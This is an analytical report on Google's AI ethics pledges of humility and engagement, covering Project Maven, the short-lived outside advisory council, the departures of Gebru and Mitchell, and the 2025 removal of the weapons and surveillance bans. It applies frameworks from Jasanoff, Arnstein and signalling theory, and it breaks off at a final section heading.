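# Corporate pledges of humility and outside engagement in AI development, and how to assess them

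## What Google promised in 2018 and what keeping it would mean

On 7 June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a blog post titled *AI at Google: our principles*. He promised that the company would approach artificial intelligence (AI) with "humility, a commitment to internal and external engagement, and a willingness to adapt" as it learned more. Other AI companies have since promised to consult employees, experts and the public. This report calls such promises humility pledges. The company publicly commits to treating its own judgment about AI as fallible, listening to others, and changing course when it finds it was wrong. Internal engagement means hearing employees on a decision, whether through a consultation, a review body, a letter, a reporting channel or a union. External engagement means hearing people outside the company, such as advisers, evaluators, critics,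 governments and the public.

Many other organizations published AI principles around the same time as Google. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, of which 2 dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Pichai was writing after more than 4,000 Google employees had signed a letter against a military contract, as Digital Trends reported in June 2018.

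Just before the sentence on humility, Pichai had called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern research, products and business decisions. Some come close to that description, such as Google's pledge not to design or deploy AI in four areas: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. But the wording has gaps. Google would still go ahead with a project that carried a material risk of harm if it judged the benefits to be substantially greater, and Pichai added that work with the military would continue in fields such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment. *Google's principles for developing AI aren't good enough* (2018), published in The Next Web a day later, criticized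 the policy for leaving too much "wiggle room".

A journalist who found Google building AI to aim missiles would know that the company had broken its word. To judge whether it had broken its pledges of humility, engagement and adaptation, the journalist would first have to decide what those look like in practice. Pichai did not name a body that would hear outsiders, or give anyone beyond Google's management the power to hold the company to what he had written.

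### Humility

A company can profess humility without acting on it, so it helps to have an account of humility as a practice. Sheila Jasanoff, a professor of science and technology studies at Harvard, had supplied one fifteen years earlier. *Technologies of Humility* (Jasanoff, 2003) argued that governments relied too heavily on predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, which she called "technologies of hubris". Experts who use these methods concentrate on the risks they already know how to measure and become too confident in the results. They also exclude people who cannot state their objections in the experts' terms, and they are slow to notice when a method's assumptions are wrong. Toxicologists, for instance, kept refining their tests of single chemicals although people are usually exposed to many at once. After a US-designed chemical plant in Bhopal, India,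 released a gas that killed thousands, the industry improved its internal accounting and its communication about risk, but nobody developed a way to assess the danger of moving a technology between very different industrial cultures.

"Technologies of humility" is her name for methods and habits of thought that start from the limits of foresight. She gave them four points to attend to, each with a question:

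- Framing: what is the purpose, and have the experts posed the problem too narrowly?
- Vulnerability: who will be hurt, given their history and circumstances as well as their biology?
- Distribution: who benefits?
- Learning: how can we know, when people in power and people at the margins may explain the same failure differently?

On this account, Pichai's pledge of humility is in tension with his ban on harmful technologies. The ban has an exception that depends on a cost-benefit analysis, which Google performs on its own products. Jasanoff wanted to complement such analysis rather than abolish it, and a reader would look for evidence of this in Google's conduct. Before a launch, managers would publish what they could not predict along with what they had tested. While they could still drop the project, they would ask the people it might hurt whether the company was solving the right problem.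 Where nobody could say how bad the harm might be, they would sometimes hold back. After a failure, they would take seriously the account of those who suffered it, including the possibility that the company should never have built the system.

Timing matters a good deal here. Jasanoff complained that governments often use ethics committees as "end-of-pipe" devices, which reassure the public once the real choices are over, and that the reforms of her day left the public out of corporate decisions at the design stage altogether. Her main corporate example ended in a fight. When rumours spread that Monsanto, an agricultural company, might acquire a technique for making seeds sterile, an activist organisation campaigned worldwide until Monsanto backed down. (She was candid that her four points were untested and might prove too weak to change institutions. They are a guide to what to look for,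 with no record of success behind them.)

### Engagement

Humility is hard to observe. Engagement has the opposite trouble, since a company can display it by holding a meeting.

Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, faced the same trouble with American officials who claimed to involve poor neighbourhoods in federal programmes such as urban renewal. She sorted their practices into eight rungs, according to how much power residents had over the outcome. She did not count the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, as participation at all: officials set up a committee to win support, or to correct the people sitting on it. Informing, consultation and placation were "tokenism". Residents held real power only under partnership, delegated power or citizen control. For an AI company the ladder comes down to three levels:

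- Informing. The company tells employees or the public what it has decided. Publishing a set of principles is informing.
- Consulting. The company asks for views and keeps the decision. Surveys and roundtables belong here. An advisory council whose advice management may ignore is only a little higher, on the rung Arnstein called placation.
- Sharing power. Other people hold seats, a veto or a negotiated right, and the company cannot alter the arrangement by itself.

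Two of Arnstein's cases show how much the power residents get from participation can vary. In New Haven, officials told 300 residents that their meeting was an example of participation in planning, then asked for a show of hands on whether anyone opposed a health clinic. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's application for federal money, rewrote its section on participation, and won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee. No plan could go to the city council until their organisation had reviewed it and both sides had negotiated any differences. Arnstein found significant power-sharing in only about fifteen of the first seventy-five cities in the programme, and residents' anger had brought it about in all but one of them. On that record, a company that volunteers to share power would be unusual.

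Attendance figures do not show which rung of Arnstein's ladder a consultation reached. Arnstein wrote that officials measured participation by how many people came to meetings or answered questionnaires. In *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), Google similarly counted more than 100 workshops, panels and other events with thousands of stakeholders. It also reported that it had held confidential roundtables in ten countries on early versions of the principles. This detail is more useful because it shows that participants spoke while the text could still change. But Google did not report what they had asked for, or which words it changed as a result.

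Consultation can matter even when the company makes the final decision. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that the shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

Listening does not oblige a company to agree. Employees and outside experts disagree among themselves, and some of them are wrong. A company has kept a promise to engage if it hears an objection in time, answers it with reasons and goes ahead. If it drops a project only because a newspaper found out, it may not have engaged with anybody. The relevant measure is counterfactual change, which is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the pledge or the input. Nobody can directly observe what it would have done, so the closest evidence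 an outsider is likely to get is a draft that changed after comments, or a dated record of a plan that managers then abandoned. If a company consults for years without changing a single decision, it becomes hard to believe that the consultation serves any purpose.

### Adaptation

An adaptation clause is the part of a pledge in which a company reserves the right to change the pledge as it learns. The company can use the clause to strengthen the pledge or to weaken it. If Google's engineers discovered that a product they had thought harmless was helping stalkers, the company could invoke the clause to add a fifth prohibited area. It could also invoke the clause to delete an item from the prohibited list if its sales staff learned that a government would pay well for it. *Talk Is Easy* (Pillai, 2025) reports that Google dropped the list in February 2025.

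Such a clause is consistent with humility, since a company that could never revise its rules would be stuck with its early errors. But Pichai tied adaptation to learning, so it is fair to ask what the company learned, and whether the new evidence was about the harm or only about the drawbacks of avoiding it. It also matters who can make the change. Google kept the power to rewrite its rules alone, whereas in Arnstein's partnerships neither side could rewrite the ground rules without the other.

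### Ethics washing, cheap talk and costly signals

Ethics washing is the use of ethical language or ethics bodies to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes ethics used this way as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". Green retells the account of Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had four ethicists among its 52 members. The group assigned Metzinger to draft "red lines" that AI applications should not cross, and industry representatives had them removed.

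Green concludes that the vagueness of corporate ethics may well be deliberate. Bietti (2022), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns critics against trivialising ethics and moral philosophy because companies have misused the words. Both points seem right for pledges like Google's. Vague wording is a good reason to examine a company's conduct, but weak evidence of what that conduct will be.

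Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or break without penalty. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, described it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". A man selling a used car will say that it runs beautifully whatever its condition, because he wants the sale, so a sensible buyer learns nothing from hearing it. If he tells his own daughter that the brakes are bad, she can believe him, because he wants her to be safe. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, teaching notes from MIT, explains that talk carries no information when the speaker always wants the same response, but can carry some when the interests of speaker and listener partly align. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the belief that talk generally works and the belief that it is never credible. Google and the public both want to avoid an accident that would disgrace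 the company, so its statements about accidents may carry some information. Their interests diverge over a lucrative contract that the public dislikes.

A costly signal is an act that is informative because its expense would probably deter an insincere company. Suppose the car seller offers a year of free repairs, which lets him charge £300 more. If the car is sound, he expects to spend £50 on repairs and gain £250. If he knows the gearbox is failing, he expects to spend £800 and lose £500. Only the seller of a sound car has a reason to make the offer, so the buyer can learn from it that the car is sound, which she could not learn from the seller's praise.

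*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations, describes the two standard ways to make a signal costly. The sender can spend money up front (sunk costs) or make a commitment that it will lose something by breaking (tied hands). Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) apply both to AI in a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and count political and reputational losses as well as money. By that standard, a precise public promise can tie a company's hands a little, because people notice when the company breaks it. Google's list of prohibited applications did this to some extent, but the sentence on humility hardly did.

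The absence of a costly signal is harder to interpret, because a company may mean what it says and still be unwilling to bear the expense alone. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the possibility that even well-intentioned companies cannot afford better practices, which would make good conduct a collective action problem.

### Five questions to ask of a pledge

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) proposed six minimum criteria for telling serious ethical frameworks from thin ones. He asked for early and regular participation by everyone concerned, independent outside oversight, openness about why decisions were made, and a stable list of standards that its makers can justify. He also asked that ethics not replace human rights, and that companies state what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law. A company could meet most of these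 criteria while giving up little and making the same decisions it would have made anyway. The following questions therefore cover participation, openness and stability, as Wagner's criteria do, but also whether a pledge changes the company's decisions and what the company gives up to keep it.

1. Could an outsider see whether the company kept its promise? This depends on how precise the wording was, and on whether anyone independent had access to the facts.
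2. Did the company hear people before it decided? A hearing after the contract is signed or the product is on sale counts for much less.
3. Did a decision change because of them? Agreement is not required, but there should be some trace of a plan that would otherwise have gone differently.
4. Did the company give up money, time or power? A lost contract, a delayed release and a veto in someone else's hands are all prices, and their size matters relative to what the company stood to gain.
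5. How did the company make and explain later revisions? The points to check are who could approve the change, whether the company announced it openly, and what it said it had learned.

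## Google from 2018 to 2021: the military contract, the principles and the outside council

### Project Maven

When Pichai published the AI principles in June 2018, Google was nine months into the contract that had prompted them. It supplied image-recognition software for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to label buildings and other objects in drone video so that Air Force analysts could identify targets more easily. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018) that "saving lives was the overarching intent".

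Google's sales staff expected the work to grow. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes messages from September 2017 in which Aileen Black, of the defence sales team, told colleagues that Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. She expected spending to rise to $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept treats that sum as Google's own expected revenue, though Black may have meant the budget of the whole programme. She also linked Maven to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, apparently referring to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

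In the same emails, executives worried about publicity. The contract ran through another firm, ECS Federal, and its terms barred press releases without mutual consent. Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's head scientist, warned that the deal would be "red meat to the media". Black thought the news would get out anyway and suggested releasing it on Google's own terms. Google did not announce the deal, and most employees learned of Maven in late February 2018, after a colleague wrote about it on the company's internal social network.

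According to *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), several senior engineers had already taken their objections to management by then, but the work had continued. A group of employees wrote to Pichai that "Google should not be in the business of war", in a letter that Global News printed in full. They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy against building warfare technology. More than 3,000 employees had signed by mid-April (Fortune, 2018) and nearly 4,000 by May (Gizmodo, 2018), when about a dozen people were resigning in protest. The total eventually reached nearly 5,000, according to Kowitt.

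Managers responded with extensive consultation, including three town halls on the ethics of AI. An attendee told Gizmodo that the speakers included both opponents and supporters of Maven. At a weekly staff meeting in March, an employee who had left the Defense Department to avoid working on military technology asked how she could tell management that this was not okay. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, answered that being able to ask the question there was itself a powerful voice. Greene told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million, well below the figure in Black's email. Employees who resigned complained to Gizmodo that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less interested in objections to them.

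Outside the town halls, the organisers made sure that somebody asked about Maven at every weekly meeting, kept count of who had quit, and in a few cases refused to interview job candidates. On 1 June Greene told employees that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

### Whether the principles caused the retreat

Pichai published the principles on 7 June, six days after Greene announced that Google would not renew the Maven contract, so Google cannot have made that decision after finding that Maven broke principles it had already adopted. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), three people who attended the meeting recalled Greene giving a different reason, that the backlash had been bad for the company. They also recalled her saying that Google had pursued the contract when it was actively seeking military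 work.

The case for the principles is stronger if one starts earlier. Around the time the news broke, a Google spokesperson said the company was drafting "policies and safeguards" for machine learning. Fortune, citing Defense One, reported that Greene told a town hall in April that Google would take on no more work like Maven until it had ethical principles, and that she was sorry it had signed without them. In her June post, she wrote that at the start of the negotiations "we saw the need for a set of principles". If that is right, Google recognised the need in 2017, signed the contract anyway, and finished the principles only after thousands of employees had protested. One employee told Gizmodo that the ethical concerns "should have been addressed before we entered this contract".

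It is also unclear whether the principles would have ruled Maven out. They prohibited weapons and technologies whose principal purpose or implementation was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Google had consistently maintained that its software only flagged images for a human to review, and a company lawyer could have argued that this fell outside the ban. Google also kept working on the contract after publishing the principles. Greene refused to cancel it, because "Google Cloud honors its contracts", and promised to complete the work in a way consistent with the new rules. She separately announced that Google would not seek further Maven contracts.

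Pichai gave the protest less credit. "We don't run the company by referendum," he told a New York Times conference later that year, adding that he had listened to the people who were actually building AI. That may also be true, but it would still mean that employees changed the decision, even if they were a smaller and more senior group.

The protest most likely ended Google's part in Maven, and the principles probably recorded that concession and extended it to weapons in general. The episode is unusually good evidence that the protest changed what Google did, because leaked emails show what the company had planned. It had been earning about $10 million a year from the contract and hoped for far more. But there is little evidence here that Google would listen without being forced to. Engineers had raised the problem privately, and the contract continued. Managers gave way after the letter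 had reached the New York Times and people had begun to resign.

Any independent effect of the principles should appear in Google's later decisions. In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud-computing contract, days before bids were due. In a statement reproduced in The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*, the company said it withdrew because it could not be sure the work would align with its AI principles and because parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. It also complained that the Pentagon planned to choose a single supplier, and said it would have bid for parts of the work if several had been allowed.

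Each of these reasons could have been enough. Without the certifications, Google could not have performed the whole contract, and competitors already thought that Amazon, which had long supplied cloud computing to the CIA, was the favorite. If Google had one chance in ten of winning the $10 billion contract, it gave up only $1 billion in expected revenue by not bidding. Still, the ethical reason was probably not a pure pretext. The winner would have had little control over how the military used its technology, which would have been awkward to explain for a company that had just renounced weapons. The principles seem to have made an unpromising bid less attractive. Google remained interested in working for the military, however, and Black told an interviewer that it was "heavily pursuing" Pentagon contracts open to several cloud suppliers (Edwards, 2018).

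Google faced another test when its Maven contract ran out. Kent Walker, the senior vice president for global affairs, confirmed in an email to staff that Google would not renew, but said that another technology company was taking over the work and would run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers, without Google's AI services. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, could not learn which parts of Maven the servers would support or what Google would be paid. Renting out computers is significantly different from building the object-recognition system that runs on them, but that difference might not have reassured an employee who had signed the letter because Google "should not be in the business of war".

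Google did not become much more open with its employees either. In August 2018, two months after Pichai had promised internal engagement, most of Google's staff learned from the press that the company was working on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Google said the project was exploratory and therefore still confidential. After another round of protest and resignations, it had reassigned the Dragonfly staff by the end of the year. Kowitt reports that 74% of respondents to the annual staff survey had confidence in Pichai and his management team, down 18 percentage points from the year before.

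### Training and internal reviews

A year after publishing the principles, Google released a progress update that described how it was applying them and gave the number of workshops and roundtables it had held. More than 10,000 employees had taken training on unfair bias in machine learning. Around 200, including more than 50 senior leaders, had attended an in-person course in technology ethics, and Google hoped that thousands would take a video version by the end of 2019.

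Google had also built a review process with several levels. A "responsible innovation" team of researchers, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers handled daily assessments. A group of senior experts from across the parent company, Alphabet, advised on particular cases and had authority over launches, and top executives took the hardest questions. Google reported that it had reviewed "hundreds" of AI projects in the year, and described three of them:

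- Researchers had written a paper on a speech system that could adapt to a new voice with much less data than usual. Reviewers considered whether people might use it to impersonate others, judged the risk limited, and allowed publication. Google did not plan to release the models or the code for creating them from arbitrary recordings.
- Cloud AI Hub was a service through which organisations could share machine learning components. Google launched it after the team had planned how to deal with harmful content.
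- Google Translate had tended to make doctors male and nurses female when the original language did not specify. Google changed it to show both versions of some translations.

The speech case is the most informative, because Google held something back. But Google stopped none of the three projects, and it did not report how many other projects it had rejected, delayed or altered. The same account could have come from a process that approved everything or one that rejected half the projects it reviewed. The update did not name the executives who decided hard cases, and no outsider had checked their decisions. It also left out the approval of Maven's new contractor, which became known through Walker's leaked email. That would have been a good example to publish, since employees and the public had strong views about it.

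Training figures have the same weakness as the attendance figures that Arnstein distrusted. Teaching 200 people takes some effort, but the number doesn't show whether the course changed any product.

### The outside council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), which might have provided some outside scrutiny. The council was to consider some of the company's most complex challenges under the principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, who would meet four times that year, beginning in April. Google planned to publish a report summarising their discussions.

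The council had little formal power. According to MIT Technology Review (2019), Walker said that it would have no set agenda and could not veto projects, but that its reports would "help keep us honest". On Arnstein's ladder, this is placation. The timing was more promising. Joanna Bryson (2019), a council member, recalls in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that the first meeting would have spent a whole day looking for faults in a proposed policy on face recognition. Google was offering outsiders a draft it could still change, on a commercially important subject, which is more than most corporate consultations offer.

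The meeting never took place. Employees objected to two of the members. Dyan Gibbens ran Trumbull, which developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and her appointment revived the dispute over Maven. Most of the anger was about Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In an open letter on 1 April, employees called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and cited her opposition to the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity.

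Their argument was partly about AI. Some systems had misidentified transgender people, and an employee who helped draft the letter told MIT Technology Review (*Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council*, 2019) that the people hurt when AI fails are the same ones Heritage's policies "are already aiming to harm". The signatories wanted representatives of vulnerable communities at the centre of decisions about AI. Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google engineer who signed, told Kowitt (*Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*, 2019) that staff had been asking the company to include marginalised people and employees in its discussions of AI, and that it had done the opposite.

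Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, withdrew from the council on 30 March, saying it was not the right forum for him. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, stayed but called the invitation to James "a grave error" in a statement quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019). He thought Google had misjudged what it meant to have representative views, and hoped she would resign. By the evening of 1 April, 855 employees had signed the letter. The total later reached nearly 2,500 employees, along with more than 300 people outside the company, according to Common Dreams. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google closed it. The company said ATEAC could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that it would "find different ways of getting outside opinions".

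Two parts of Pichai's promise had conflicted. Google listened to its employees and, as a result, lost the council through which it had meant to listen to outsiders. The petition had asked only for James's removal, but management chose to close the whole council. The organisers were still pleased, and announced that "we did this together". Google could have delayed the first meeting, added members or explained why it wanted James. Any of those would have been uncomfortable, whereas the council was easy to give up because it was advisory and had no powers.

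The Heritage Foundation saw political breadth as the council's purpose. Its *Google Caves to the Intolerant Left, Betraying Its Own Ideals* describes James as a source of balance in a left-leaning industry, a black, conservative woman whose experience few people in Silicon Valley could match. James complained in her own article, *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, that she had met hostility instead. These objections have some merit, because Google's products affect people of every political opinion, and if employees can exclude any outsider whose views they find offensive, the company will hear mainly from outsiders who agree with its staff. The roughly 2,500 signatures also do not establish what most of the staff thought, since Google's parent company had more than 100,000 employees.

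The employees could reply that adding breadth was not enough to qualify someone for the council. A hospital would not appoint an opponent of vaccination to its safety board for the sake of balance, and they thought that James's positions threatened the people whom faulty AI was most likely to hurt. The strength of this reply depends on what the council was for. A panel of technical experts did not particularly need a think-tank president, but one meant to represent the public would have needed conservatives, along with many more people without titles. Google mixed the two, placing computer scientists and a philosopher beside a former diplomat and a political leader, without explaining whom any of them represented. MIT Technology Review suggested that Google had another motive, to placate right-wing critics. Pichai met President Trump at about the time of the announcement, and Trump tweeted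 afterwards that they had discussed "political fairness".

In the progress update, Google conceded that it had not consulted enough on what expertise the council needed, what its role should be, or how the company would take its views into account. One would settle those questions before inviting anybody. The admission is a decent example of humility after a failure. It describes the same mistake as in the Maven affair, since managers had again made the decision before learning what employees thought of it.

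Google named no successor to the council in the update. It reported discussions with policymakers, civil society groups and experts in ten countries, including Poland and China, and promised to "explore additional forums for external engagement". Separate conversations thus replaced the council, with no announced membership or schedule and no planned public report. Google's similarly named Advanced Technology Review Council was an internal panel, added after the Maven protests. Even a weak external council would have given eight outsiders a regular position from which to complain in public if Google ignored them, and therefore much more leverage than guests at private meetings have.

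Some of the employees who had organised these protests believed that Google punished them for it. Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group and had opposed Maven, wrote that after the council closed, the company told her to give up her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. Google denied any retaliation. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland who had resigned over Maven, told the journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the company had learned from Maven to crack down on internal communication, and that it had closed many mailing lists and the internal social network. Laura Nolan is a critic of Google and had left by then. But most employees had first heard of Maven on that network, and its loss would have made the next protest harder to organise.

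### The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

With no outside council, Google depended more on critics it employed. The best known worked on its Ethical AI team, which Margaret Mitchell formed in late 2017 and led jointly with Timnit Gebru from September 2018. Gebru had helped show that commercial systems for detecting gender in photographs were far less accurate for Black women than for white men. Before she joined, she had also signed a letter from outside researchers opposing Maven.

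The team had some influence. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that team members persuaded engineers to remove gendered pronouns from Gmail's suggested replies. They also helped convince Google to limit its face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold such technology for almost any use. This restriction is one of the clearer cases from these years of internal advice costing Google money, and the progress update does not include it among its three examples. More often, the team struggled to get attention. Mitchell remembered people who "really appreciated what I was saying, and then nothing happened".

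In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The paper was about large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous quantities of writing, mostly taken from the web. It gathered earlier findings on the energy that training consumes and on the difficulty of knowing what biases such large collections of text contain, and presented no new experiments. It mentioned BERT, a model of this kind that Google already used in its search engine, more than a dozen times.

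Gebru had told colleagues about the paper early. Jeff Dean, the head of research, wrote that he would learn from reading it, and Marian Croak, an executive on the internal review council, asked for a copy. The paper passed Google's internal review, and its authors submitted it to a conference. In late November, Megan Kacholia, an executive, gave Gebru about a week to withdraw it or take the Google authors' names off it. Kacholia sent Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a list of the paper's supposed flaws and told him to read it to Gebru but not hand it over. Gebru wrote six pages in reply, asking how she might revise the paper.

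She then offered to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave after making arrangements for her team. On the same day she wrote to a mailing list for women in Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and calling its diversity programmes a waste of time. The next day, early in December, Kacholia rejected the offer and ended her employment immediately, citing parts of the message as inappropriate conduct for a manager.

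Gebru says that Google fired her out of a mixture of racism, sexism and censorship, while Google maintains that she resigned. Both sides can point to the same email, in which she said that she would leave on certain conditions and at a later date. Because Google chose the date she left, calling her departure a resignation is generous to Google.

The two sides also disagree about the paper. Dean told staff that it "didn't meet our bar for publication", partly because one of its eight sections left out newer research on making language models use less energy. He also said the authors had not followed the approval process. Many AI researchers found the objection about missing research unconvincing, since authors usually just add missing citations, and the conference accepted the paper. Gebru and others believed Google had suppressed criticism of a technology with commercial potential. One employee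 with experience of the review process told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads".

Other explanations are possible. Some people at Google suspected that rival responsible AI teams, which worked more closely with product managers, were defending their territory. One researcher described Gebru's behaviour towards colleagues as "very far outside the norm", and even some who agreed thought Google had handled her clumsily. Simonite could not find out who had decided to block the paper or why. Google told him that managers had held back their feedback partly because they feared Gebru would spread it around the company. Gebru had asked how to correct her work, so this fear is odd unless the managers expected other employees to find the feedback unconvincing.

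Mitchell believed that discrimination led to Gebru's removal, and wrote a program to collect notes about incidents from her company email. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, so the team lost both its leaders in under three months. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies and taken confidential business documents out of the company. Her lawyers said she was fired after "raising concerns of race and gender equity". Both accounts could be true, since she may have broken a security rule and Google may have been glad of a reason to fire her.

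Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter of protest, and nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai to question his commitment to preventing harm from AI. Gebru's team sent him a list of demands that included an apology and her reinstatement. David Baker, a director who had spent 16 years at the company, resigned, and Bengio left for Apple. The organisers of an academic conference on fairness in technology dropped Google as a sponsor. Google did not reverse any decision in response, although it had done so after the Maven protest, which involved a few thousand signatures and about a dozen resignations. One reason may be that Google could abandon a military contract without questioning its main business, whereas language models were becoming part of search.

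After an internal review of Gebru's exit, Dean apologised for not having "handled this situation with more sensitivity". Google announced several changes:

- It put Croak in charge of all its teams working on responsible AI.
- Top executives' performance reviews would take account of progress on workforce diversity.
- Researchers would get firmer guidance on the company's research goals and priorities. A Google source explained that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other specialists.

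The diversity measure addressed Gebru's long-standing complaint that leaders faced no consequences for poor results. The guidance on research went against her request to know who judged a paper and on what grounds, because Google gave more influence to the departments with the most to lose from an unwelcome finding. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained internally that after Gebru's departure company lawyers had altered his paper on language models, playing down the problems it described and deleting references to Google's own technology. He compared their intervention to "Big Brother stepping in".

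Before she was fired, Mitchell tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would strengthen the argument that Google could police itself. In May 2021 Dean admitted to an interviewer that the company had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. Soon afterwards, at its annual developer conference, Google announced that large language models would become more central to its search engine and voice assistant.

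## Google in 2025 and 2026: the revised principles and the Pentagon agreement

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list of AI applications that it had promised in 2018 not to pursue. It announced its revised principles in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, by Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. Much of the post covered the company's annual report on responsible AI and its safety framework for advanced models. Hassabis and Manyika wrote further down that Google was updating its principles to focus on "three core tenets", but they did not mention the list.

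### What changed in the text

Anyone can compare the two versions, because Google left Pichai's 2018 post online with a note at the top about the update. The post set out seven objectives and four prohibited areas. The replacement, Google's *AI Principles*, has three headings (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress) with a few commitments under each.

| Subject | 2018 | February 2025 |
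|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No weapons or other technologies whose main purpose or implementation is to injure people | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | No technologies for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Not mentioned |
| International law and human rights | No technologies whose purpose contravenes them | Appropriate oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms "to align with" them |
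| Weighing of harm | Nothing likely to cause overall harm; benefits must substantially outweigh risks | Likely benefits must substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
| Accountability | Opportunities for feedback, explanations and appeal | Feedback mechanisms |
| Listening and learning | Humility, internal and external engagement, willingness to adapt | Learning as AI advances; collaboration with researchers; engagement with governments and civil society |

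Suppose a government bought software from Google to track a religious minority. Under the 2018 text, a journalist could have pointed to the ban on surveillance that violates international norms. Under the revised text, the journalist would have to show that Google's oversight or due diligence had not been "appropriate", which would require knowing what had happened inside the company. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), called the new wording "an almost meaningless reference to human rights".

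Hassabis and Manyika kept the cost-benefit test nearly word for word, and with the prohibitions gone it is the main test left. They also said, as the old text had, that they would consider whether a customer needed custom research or only general-purpose technology that was already widely available, a consideration that became important a year later.

The word "humility" appears in neither the new principles nor the post announcing them. Google still says it will work with governments, civil society and academic researchers, but it no longer lists employees. Hassabis and Manyika kept the adaptation clause, promising to "adapt and refine our approach as we all learn over time".

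### The reasons, and the question of consultation

Hassabis and Manyika argued that AI had changed since 2018 from a niche research topic into something billions of people used every day. Governments and international bodies such as the G7 had since published frameworks that gave companies common standards. The two executives described a global competition for leadership in AI. They wanted democracies to lead, and thought companies that shared democratic values should work with governments on AI that "supports national security".

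The point about competition is a serious one, since someone who opposed all military AI in 2018 could honestly have changed their mind by 2025 because hostile governments were building it anyway. But this argument is about the consequences of abstaining. Hassabis and Manyika did not report finding that AI weapons or AI surveillance were less dangerous than Google had believed. They wrote that experience and research had deepened their understanding of AI's "potential and risks", without saying what they now understood. The competition argument also doesn't obviously require deleting the whole list. Google could have allowed work on air defence and kept its ban on surveillance that violates international norms, which democracies are supposed to respect too.

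The post gives no sign that Google consulted employees or outsiders about the change. It mentions work with experts from industry, academia and government, but in connection with the safety framework. By contrast, Google had reported holding roundtables in ten countries on early versions of the 2018 principles. Google may also have consulted people privately in 2025, though it could easily have said so in the post. One Google worker told Truthout that opposition to being in the "business of war", a phrase from the 2018 protest letter, was widespread among staff (*Google Drops Pledge to Not Use AI to Develop Weapons, Surveillance Technologies*, 2025).

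According to AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), when the news agency asked about the missing promises, a Google spokesperson referred it to the blog post, which did not mention them.

Three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, sent Pichai a letter on 19 February with seven questions to answer by 7 March (U.S. Senate, 2025). They asked why Google had removed the limits on weapons and surveillance, whether it was already developing products that the old list would have excluded, and how it would carry out the oversight and testing that the new principles promised. In the last question, they asked whether Google would consult workers, experts and affected communities before any AI development that conflicted with the 2018 principles, and if not, why not. Agreeing to this would have restored some of the promised engagement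 without restoring the prohibitions. Google does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have answered in private.

A year later, in its next progress report, Google (2026) wrote that it had updated the principles "to reflect our latest understanding of the opportunities and risks" of AI.

### The drone contest

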